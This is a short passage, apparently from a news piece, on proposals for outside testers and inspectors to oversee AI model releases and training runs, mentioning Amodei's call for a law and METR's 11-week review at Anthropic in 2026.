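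Amodei welcomed the measure but wants a law to set the limits, with public agencies or licensed testers able to block a model. Companies could begin with an agreement about releases, because launches are public and testers can then examine the model's safeguards. An agreement about training would need inspectors inside each company. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff about the pace of the company's progress. Inspectors with similar access could confirm when a training run started and whether a company was keeping a promise to wait.
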